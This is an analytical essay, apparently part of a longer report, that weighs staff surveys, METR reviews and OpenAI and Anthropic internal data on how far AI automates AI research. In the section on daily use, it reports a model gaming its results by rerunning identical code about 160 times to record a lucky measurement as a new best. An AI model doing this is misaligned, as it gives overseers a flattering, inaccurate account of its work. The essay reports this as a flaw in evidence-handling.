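Anthropic argued that asking its own researchers might be cheaper and more accurate than building a representative set of tasks. This is a good argument, because the staff know the work, use the models every day, and have tasks that don't go out of date. In November 2025, 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, each spent over two hours trying Claude Opus 4.5 on their own research.

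Anthropic surveyed 16 people about Claude Opus 4.6, deliberately including some who weren't heavy users. It asked whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would more likely than not make the model a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher.

| Model | Staff asked | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | None said yes, but two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | Median 100%, mean 220% |
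| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2 said it already could, 3 said it was likely within three months, 11 said it was unlikely | Median 100%, mean 152% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 said it already could, 4 gave a 50% chance within three months | Average of about four times the output without AI |

Anthropic then contacted the five people who had given Claude Opus 4.6 a positive answer, because some of their other answers didn't fit with it. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that each of the five had either had a different or easier threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection. It recorded the result as none out of 16, which became the main evidence that the model was below the threshold.

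Anthropic didn't follow up with any respondents about Claude Mythos Preview, though it suspected that follow-up would have lowered the numbers. Before any follow-up, about three in ten respondents gave a positive answer for each of these two models, even though Claude Mythos Preview was much stronger. The questions and respondents weren't identical, but a measure that barely changes between models of such different strength isn't very informative.

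Anthropic also changed how it interpreted the answers. In November, it would rule a model out if fewer than half of respondents thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job and the median productivity gain was less than threefold. It set no such rule for Claude Opus 4.6. Under the November rule, Claude Mythos Preview's reported fourfold gain would probably have prevented Anthropic from ruling it out. By April the company had a different threshold, and it estimated that the fourfold gain had less than doubled the pace of progress. Still, a descriptor written in advance should make this kind of change visible.

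### METR's review of the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

METR's most damaging objection is that the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", covers too wide a range. Someone who put the chance of replacement at 45% would have chosen the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded a unanimous "no" even though its staff thought the model might well cross the threshold. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write any percentage.

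The wording probably also pushed answers toward lower risk. The survey told respondents that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model needed stronger safeguards. The key question came under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk, and an employee may find it harder to defend an alarming answer in a private message than to tick a box. METR called these issues minor. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

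METR also considered the small sample a minor problem, and the arithmetic supports this. If 16 randomly chosen people all sincerely say no, as many as 17% of staff might still say yes if asked. That would matter if a single convincing yes were alarming. But the threshold concerned entry-level research in general, and Anthropic expected a model that crossed it to get many positive answers across most of its teams, so a larger sample of people ticking "<50%" wouldn't have helped much.

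METR also learned that one of the five people never directly answered the question in the follow-up, although Anthropic had counted that person as a no. An accurate summary would have reported fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to scaffolding, a word omitted from the Risk Report.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on the model's months of public use, during which nobody had credibly reported that the model had automated a key field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, which limits how independent any such review can be, but Anthropic removed nothing from it.

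### Can people judge their own speed?

METR was sceptical about the staff's answers partly because of its own experiments. In 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools on each task. The developers expected the tools to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

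The developers in the trial used models from early 2025, which were much weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and many had little practice with their tool. Anthropic's staff had far more practice, so there is no reason to assume that their estimates were wrong by the same amount or that AI was slowing them down. But the trial shows that people who know their work thoroughly can misjudge even whether a tool makes them faster or slower. Anthropic's respondents had a harder question, since they also had to guess what a model could do with scaffolding that didn't exist yet.

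METR's follow-up suggests that newer models do speed developers up, but METR couldn't measure by how much. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so the true gain was probably larger than the data showed. Many developers had also begun running several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

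Self-reports exaggerated the benefit in the first trial, and the second trial's measurements probably understated it, so a company can't correct its staff's estimates by discounting them by a fixed percentage. It would do better to ask staff to record what happened, such as which tasks they gave the model and how many of the results they kept, and have someone else estimate the overall gain.

### Falling back on daily use

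By April 2026 Anthropic was not relying on the test suites and was relying little on the staff survey. It placed Claude Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively and the model did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The executive responsible for the policy made this judgement after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic conceded that such a judgement is hard for outsiders to check.

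It did publish some examples. In one, after the model had finished making a program faster, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best. In another, it gave two confident and contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's own software interface worked, when a single test would have settled the question. Both failures involve the model's judgement about evidence, a weakness that the tests with automatic scoring would hardly reveal. A tester who keeps the best of 30 attempts is choosing results in much the same way as the model did in the first example.

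Anthropic also said the survey was "consistent with" the model not being a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos*, objected that this was the wrong question, because many results would be consistent with a model being below a threshold. The results should instead be used to test whether the model could be above it, and a survey in which one person in 18 thinks the model has already crossed the threshold doesn't come close to ruling that out.

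Benzinga (2026) reported in August that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, though not twice as fast, but was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were saturating. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### "Entry-level researcher" names a person

The respondents to Anthropic's survey all worked at the company that had written the threshold, but they had different ideas of what an entry-level researcher's job was. They had only a job title and a few words about tooling to work from, whereas Indiana's panels agreed on a "just barely" description of a pupil before they placed any bookmarks.

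A job title leaves out most of what the person does, because employers can take it for granted. Someone who can complete a difficult one-day task can nearly always remember what went wrong earlier in the week and tell which of two requests matters more to the company. A model may be able to do the task but neither of the other things. Respondents reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week of entry-level work in less than a day with some hand-holding, but that it struggled to revise its plans when new information came in and didn't understand the organisation's priorities. A respondent's answer to whether such a model "can do the job" depends on which parts of the job they have in mind.

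The job also changes as models improve. A new researcher who hands routine coding to Claude spends more of the week on whatever Claude can't do, so what the company expects of an entry-level researcher changes too. A model could improve for years and still fall slightly short of the current job. OpenAI partly avoided this problem in its High level by comparing its researchers with how they worked in 2024.

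Many of the complaints in the survey would make better descriptors than the job title did. "Struggles to revise plans under new information" could become "changes its plan when a result contradicts it, without a prompt from the supervisor". A tester could plant such a result in a project and count how often the model revises its plan. That ability belongs in Level 3, because Level 2 tasks are so short and well specified that the plan seldom has to change.

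### The rest of Level 2

The breadth clause below names the kinds of work and requires a model to succeed at each. A clause such as "does the routine tasks of an entry-level researcher" would repeat the earlier mistake.

| Clause | Wording | Supporting result | Evidence mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth, engineering | Speeds up training code, trains small models, and writes software that helps other models do a task | Claude Opus 4.6's mean, median or average result beat Anthropic's marks for four to eight hours' work on the model training, robot and weaker-model tasks | Measured |
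| Breadth, research | Carries out small, self-contained experiments on a question that someone else has chosen | Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.65 on Anthropic's second suite | Extrapolated |
| Direction | Works without help from written instructions that give the goal, the materials and the standard for success; people choose the task and check the result | Anthropic's and METR's tasks supply these things, and models complete many of them alone | Measured |
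| Cost | Costs no more than five times as much as a person doing the work, with failed attempts and people's time included, and takes less of people's time than doing the work themselves | Staff report large productivity gains, but Anthropic gives no price per task | Extrapolated |

The research clause gets the weaker mark because Anthropic published only a weighted average with partial credit. A score of 0.65 could mean that the model completed about two thirds of the projects or that it got about two thirds of the way through each one. In one encouraging outside test, Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights in an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test those four. But they noted that the project was unusually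 easy to check, and that the model was overconfident in its conclusions and poor at judging its own ideas.

The breadth clauses leave out diagnosing failures in large training runs. OpenAI's test of 20 real delays covers this, but each problem took the company's teams more than a day, which is too long for Level 2.

The main change in direction from Level 1 is that people no longer have to supply a scoring program and can judge the result afterwards, as long as they said beforehand what would count as success. Users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported that it excelled at well-specified tasks but lacked an employee's sense of the wider goal, which fairly describes a model that meets this clause and goes no further.

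The cost clause needs its second condition because a limit of five times the staff cost is generous. Suppose an eight-hour task would cost $800 in staff time, so the limit is $4,000. Someone spends an hour writing the instructions and another hour checking each attempt, and the model succeeds half the time. An average success then takes two attempts and three hours of staff time, which costs $300 and leaves $1,850 for each attempt. But if the instructions take seven hours to write, the company spends nine hours of staff time to save eight, and the total could still be far below $4,000.

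## Success rates on real research work inside the companies

Researchers at AI companies now give so much work to coding agents (models that can read files, write code and run programs on their own) that the companies can measure how often it succeeds. At OpenAI, the agents' total running time overtook the research staff's working time during the summer of 2026. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026).

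Records of real research work inside the companies avoid some problems with test suites and staff surveys. The tasks come from the company's own projects, so their resemblance to real research isn't in dispute. They also change as the research changes, whereas a fixed suite saturates. But nobody chose the tasks to be representative, timed a person doing them, or decided beforehand what would count as success.

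### A list of research tasks and a scale of automation

To sort its records, a company needs a list of what its research staff do. Epoch AI published one in June, *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET itself is too vague to help, since the first task it lists for computer research scientists is essentially solving problems with computers.

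Epoch's list has over sixty tasks in six groups: Decide (what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources), Design (research ideas and engineering plans), Build (code and datasets), Run (training runs, tests, hardware and live models), Analyse (experiments, models and outside work) and Communicate (findings, feedback and decisions). Epoch split a task in two when it expected AI to automate the parts at very different times.

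It then rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The table paraphrases the scale. The examples, which all involve monitoring a training run, are not Epoch's.

| Rating | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | An engineer watches the charts alone |
| 1, marginal | Helps now and then, without changing how people work | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
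| 2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything | A model writes a script that plots the warning signs, and the engineer reads the plots |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | The engineer has an agent search the night's logs, then test one suspected cause |
| 4, leads | Does most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, an agent finds a faulty machine, prepares a restart and asks for permission |
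| 5, autonomous | Does everything, with little or no human involvement | The agent restarts the run, and the engineer may never hear about it |

A rating of 4 looks a lot like Level 3, but Epoch's scale doesn't factor in task length. An agent would get a 4 for leading either a ten-minute check or a three-month project. Some of the wording would also fail Perie's rules for descriptors, because two raters could easily disagree about whether an agent did "large chunks" of a task or "most" of it. Epoch calls its ratings quite subjective and warns that a list of what people do now may miss how AI systems come to do research.

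### How OpenAI graded its researchers' requests

OpenAI's September study used Epoch's groups to sort what its agents had written since January. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny share. OpenAI measured the shares in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. A decision that determined three months of research might take up a single paragraph, so it would add very little to planning's share.

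OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether the work succeeded. The company grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and excluded those with uncertain outcomes. It also left out chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Success rates generally rose between January and July, but during the latest six months people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour band. Those hours are the time a person would need to do the task. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described them as the time agents took.

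OpenAI announced in the same study that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Like Anthropic's "entry-level researcher", "intern" names a person, but OpenAI defined its term. The definition falls between Levels 2 and 3 of the scale drafted here, since well-defined tasks belong in Level 2 and work of a few days belongs in Level 3.

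### Success by length and by kind of work

On 18 November OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. Its success rates count only tasks that an agent finished without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied with the kind of work at least as much as with the length of the task. The next table combines OpenAI's summary with two press accounts of the report, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and, from the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The first and last rates cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*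 (2026), and the others probably do too.

| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments in which models train or take tests | 29% |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

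The 79% success rate for monitoring may be less impressive than it looks. If nothing goes wrong on nine checks out of ten, an agent that always reported a healthy run would be right 90% of the time. The value of the agent's monitoring depends on how many real faults it caught, which the overall rate doesn't show. Task length may also explain part of the spread in success rates, if the monitoring tasks researchers request tend to be shorter than the coding tasks.

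According to TechRadar, researchers also told OpenAI that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. The same researchers said the agents had cut some trials of experimental tools from several days to one day.

### How far to trust the rates

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. A shift toward easier requests could produce the whole rise by itself. Suppose the agents had not improved, and succeeded at 60% of easy requests and 10% of hard ones throughout. If the share of easy requests rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46%.

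The bias may run the other way. The September study found that researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on. Outside the company, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the share of individual users who gave OpenAI's Codex agent at least one job of more than eight estimated human hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The length bands correct for some of this, but not for requests that get harder without getting longer. OpenAI could settle the question by keeping a random sample of March's requests, restoring the code to its state at the time, and giving the sample to each new model. It already restores old code this way for one of its internal tests.

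Using an AI system as the grader is a separate problem. If a grader accepted 95% of good results and 15% of bad ones, a true success rate of 35% would appear as 43%. The error could grow as agents improve, because their mistakes would probably be harder to spot. People would need to regrade a sample by hand to measure the error.

I expect the missing outcomes to matter more than either of these, because the tasks with no clear outcome are probably the ones that need the most judgement.

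Suppose the grader couldn't decide on a third of all tasks and 46% of the rest succeeded. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 31%, if all the undecided tasks failed, to 64%, if they all succeeded.

The human times are also estimates. If they were all double the true times, the four- to eight-hour band would really contain tasks of two to four hours. If the estimator judged a task short because an agent had finished it quickly, or long because an agent had struggled with it, success rates would appear to fall more with task length than they really do.

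### Real work and METR's time horizons

OpenAI's success rates look low beside METR's results. The curve from METR's method that passes exactly through the two October rates, with each band placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), has a slope of 0.66 and gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring, at roughly 16 hours.

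Two points are too few to test the curve, but they do show a large gap. Part of it must come from counting any human intervention as a failure, since a researcher may step in when the agent would have recovered without help. The rest could depend on whose hours OpenAI estimated. METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in its small comparison. If OpenAI estimated hours for its own staff, 2.2 staff hours would equal 11 to 40 newcomer hours, and the two sources would roughly agree.

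The answer affects Level 2, which requires success in half of all attempts at tasks that would take a newcomer eight hours. A maintainer would take between 27 minutes and 1.6 hours on such tasks, and the October curve predicts success rates of 74% and 55% at those lengths. But if OpenAI's estimates already refer to newcomers, its agents fall short of Level 2 on real work, with a 35% success rate in the four- to eight-hour band. That clause is still marked "measured" because METR's results support it.

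The same calculation for March gives a horizon of about 51 minutes, so the horizon doubled roughly every five months. This doubling time is close to METR's 131 days, although changes in what researchers delegated could have raised or lowered it.

### What researchers would trade for the agents

OpenAI also polled 28 researchers, and 27 preferred help from the newest internal model to help from a mid-career human engineer together with a 2024 model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

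The question closely follows the wording of OpenAI's High level for self-improvement. Only 28 people were asked, but their answers were so lopsided that the small sample hardly matters. If OpenAI had picked them at random, we could infer that at least four fifths of its researchers would probably say the same.

The poll measures preference rather than impact, though. A researcher might prefer the model because it is available at any hour and never needs managing, and still get less done with it than with the engineer. The poll is better evidence than Anthropic's question about a "drop-in replacement", because people were choosing between two things they had worked with or could at least picture. It supports a judgement that the model is at or near High. It is weak evidence about Level 3, because an assistant can be very useful without ever carrying out a project of several days.

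In a second survey, 101 people said what they would give up to keep frontier agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, someone willing to lose 40% of the team must think that agents multiply the remaining people's output by at least 1.67 (1 divided by 0.6). That minimum is a large gain, but somewhat less than the doubling each person would get from an assistant as productive as they are. The questions were hypothetical.

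### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

In September Anthropic published a different sort of figure, the share of its whole AI R&D effort at each point of Epoch's scale. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers it as one of three measurements for the public, along with how well people oversee the agents and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic drew on Slack messages and other internal documents, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

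Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on over 90% of the work, including the 26% it led. Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

The large rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate the underlying change, because the scale uses only whole numbers. If a lot of the work was already close to the line between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement would have moved much of it across.

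The line between "leads" and "autonomous" also depends on what a company permits its model to do. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) relays an example in which Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If Anthropic had let Claude deploy the repair itself, the work would have been close to autonomous, possibly with no difference in the model's ability. A company can therefore keep its autonomous share at zero for as long as it likes by requiring approval, which is a sensible precaution but makes the zero a poor guide to what the model could do.

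Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% are shares of different things. OpenAI counts successes only among tasks that researchers chose to delegate, while Anthropic also includes work that nobody delegated. If researchers delegated only a tenth of their work, agents could succeed at half of the delegated work and still do only 5% of all the work.

The Rundown AI adds that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings. The weighting could matter a great deal. For example, if two tasks each used to need 100 hours of staff time, and Claude now leads one of them with 10 hours of human supervision, then Claude leads half of the work by the old hours but only 9% by the new ones (10 of 110 hours). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in having AI judge AI's work and the lack of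 a standard method.

Outsiders can't yet check much of this. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Two wordings for breadth

A breadth clause for Level 3 has to cope with success rates that run from 25% to 79% within one company. The obvious wording requires everything except the choice of direction, which people keep at this level:

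> Carries out supervised projects in designing, building, running, analysing and communicating research, and meets the reliability clause in each.

This wording prevents a high average from hiding a serious gap, but the verdict depends on how finely the tester divides the work. A hypothetical pass mark of 50%, applied to OpenAI's unaided rates, illustrates the problem. Monitoring (79%) and launching (35%) both belong to Epoch's Run group. If they were the only tasks in the group and counted equally, the group would pass with 57%, but launching would fail if judged separately. If the tester judged over sixty tasks separately instead of five groups, some task would nearly always fail, and no system would reach Level 3 until it was almost at Level 4.

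The alternative is to require a share of the work and make the tester name the rest:

> The AI carries out supervised projects in kinds of work that would fill at least half of the research staff's time without AI, and it meets the reliability clause in each kind. The tester lists the kinds of work left out.

Half is somewhat arbitrary, but it marks the point where agents can do most of the work. The phrase "without AI" keeps the weights fixed, so a kind of work doesn't count for less once agents have made it quick. However, a system could qualify while failing at something every project needs, such as launching a run.

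That danger is smaller than it seems because a project usually combines several kinds of work. At OpenAI's rates, an agent that had to launch a run, monitor it and analyse the results without help would succeed about 16% of the time, if the stages were independent. If a supervisor handled the launch, that would rise to 46%. A system that couldn't launch runs would therefore struggle to meet the reliability clause unless people helped, and the clause on direction limits how much they can help.

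The draft uses the second wording. Level 3 exists partly to give warning, so it shouldn't wait for the kind of work that is slowest to be automated, and Level 4 will require every kind anyway. Companies could make the clause easier to check by adopting a proposal from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to report an automation level for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

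### The Level 3 row

The length and reliability clauses keep the wording drafted from METR's results. Direction has three parts because the evidence for them differs so much.

| Dimension | Level 3 clause | Supporting result | Evidence mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Carries out supervised projects in kinds of work that would fill at least half of the research staff's time without AI, and meets the reliability clause in each; the tester lists the kinds left out | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August | Extrapolated |
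| Length | Carries out projects that would take a member of the research staff from three working days to about three months | OpenAI's success rates for tasks of up to eight hours | Extrapolated |
| Direction, starting point | Starts from a general request; people choose the question and approve the result | Claude's work at the "leads" level | Measured |
| Direction, corrections | Needs no more than one correction for each working day that the project would take a person | People stepped in during over half of OpenAI's successful four- to eight-hour tasks | Extrapolated |
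| Direction, changes of plan | Changes its plan when a result contradicts it, without a prompt from the supervisor | None; Anthropic's staff complained that an earlier model struggled with this | No evidence |
| Reliability | Reaches a result that the supervisor accepts in half of its projects at the bottom of the level and four in five at the top, without the supervisor taking over | 35% unaided success on OpenAI's four- to eight-hour tasks | Extrapolated |
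| Cost | Costs no more than five times as much as the staff who would otherwise do the project, with supervision and failed projects included, and takes less of people's time than doing it themselves | OpenAI's spending on agents, with no price per finished project | Extrapolated |

OpenAI's "research intern" doesn't justify a "measured" mark for length. The definition includes tasks of a few days, but it gives no completion rate for them, and the company's headline success rates stop at eight hours. Extending the October curve to a project of 24 staff hours gives an unaided success rate of 17%. With corrections allowed, the rate would be higher, perhaps much higher. If over half of successes still involved an intervention in October, the total success rate in the four- to eight-hour band would have been above 70%, although the share of successes involving an intervention has probably fallen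 as the agents improved.

In this row, a correction means telling the system that it has made a mistake or is going the wrong way. Granting permission doesn't count, and neither does a supervisor's change of mind. Without this distinction, a cautious company would appear to have weaker agents than a careless one. A new member of staff might need about one correction a day, and supervising at that rate takes much less effort than doing the work. Interruptions also delay the agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person.

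The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 each, so the average was at least $3,260. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, which means each agent day cost at least $570. At $100 an hour for staff, a three-day project would cost $2,400 without AI, which makes the limit $12,000. That would buy at most 21 agent days, before counting the cost of supervision. This is ample for many projects, but an agent that ran dozens of attempts in parallel could spend it all in an afternoon.

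The starting-point clause is the best supported in the row. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and a person's only meaningful part was setting the direction. Choosing the question is still mostly human work. Infobae reports that researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with all the main ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea alone but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

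## Evidence on replacing research teams and doubling the pace of progress

Nobody can test a model on a company's whole research programme, so the evidence for Level 4 is indirect. Some of it concerns how fast a company's models improve. The rest concerns how well models judge research ideas, since people still choose the questions at Level 3 but no longer need to at Level 4.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

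METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, staff numbers and internal surveys. Anthropic heavily redacted the public version, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

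thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings at length (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). As of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by Epoch AI that combines scores from many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

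That ratio depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and that the figure rose when METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so outsiders can't test some of the models that most affect the slope. Other methods of analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

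METR lists reasons for error in both directions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress in 2023–2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has at times understated how quickly models' effects on real work were growing.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% figure is the most important number in the assessment for the threshold, and the hardest to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted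 in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

### What a doubled pace means

AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace squares a year's growth factor rather than doubling it. Suppose effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) normally grows ninefold in a year. At double the pace, a company gets two years' growth in one, so its effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9). At m times the normal pace, it grows by a factor of 9^m in a year.

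If Anthropic's index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, a pace of 1.9 means 65-fold growth in effective compute in a year. The ends of METR's interval, 1.5 and 2.8, mean 27-fold and about 470-fold growth. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is 2, well inside METR's interval, so it is unclear from the data whether the company is above or below it.

### How a twelvefold gain fits a twofold one

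In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported half that gain. Infobae notes that METR considered the answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's gain isn't the whole company's. The twelvefold figure is compatible with a company that has only doubled its pace.

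Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 55 of them twelve times faster. Those 55 hours shrink to 4.6, the other 45 stay as they were, and the project takes 49.6 hours, or about half as long. In general,

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / g)

where f is the share of the work that AI helps with and g is the gain on that share. A researcher who thinks only of the 55 hours could honestly answer "twelve".

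Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives claims about AI productivity gains a stricter meaning. A fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy with its current AI or with no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post says it was very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing a gain that large.

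Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubled pace and works back to the gain in labour that it would require:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. (That range follows if methods normally supply between half and two thirds of progress.) Cotra widens it to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
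2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour grows, the labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the gain needed just to maintain it may be about 10 times.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that it is close to the staff's own figure of 12. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because a modest change in the assumptions could halve or double the result, and staff may not have meant "productivity" in the strict sense the calculation needs.

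Code output is a more objective measure, though a flawed one. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, calculated what the figure would imply if each new line of code were as valuable as an old one. Under that assumption, coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output in every economic model Kwa tried.

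The weakness of this evidence is that the new lines of code may be worth less. A commenter on Kwa's post suggests that people now test more ideas in code because doing so takes little effort, and find good ones about as often as before. Another comment considers a case where half of research time goes on things other than code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even instant coding could then at most double the amount of code. An eightfold increase would therefore mean that the other work had sped up too, that people were using code in place of other work, or that much of the new code was worth less.

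### Will the speed-up reach a limit?

In both the 100-hour project and Cotra's model, a 10- or 12-fold gain doubles the pace, but further gains have different effects. In the 100-hour project, if AI never touches 45% of the work, the total speed-up can't exceed 1 / 0.45, or 2.2 times the old pace, however good the models get. Anthropic would already be close to that limit. In Cotra's model, each further fourfold gain in labour doubles the rate at which methods improve, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

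The research organisation Forethought examines two physical limits on the pace of AI progress. A fixed supply of computing power restricts how many experiments a company can run at once, and training each new generation of models can take months. If training takes three months of a six-month cycle, for instance, eliminating all the other work would only double the number of generations per year. Forethought expects these limits to slow progress but thinks companies could plausibly work around them. Better methods have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so the research that these limits slow may also help to ease them.

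METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in methods, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration by now. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi.

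A doubling is compatible with a limit of 2.2, so the evidence doesn't yet favour either model by much. If Anthropic's pace reached three times the old rate for the same reasons, AI would have to be speeding up some of the 45%.

### Google DeepMind's steadier progress

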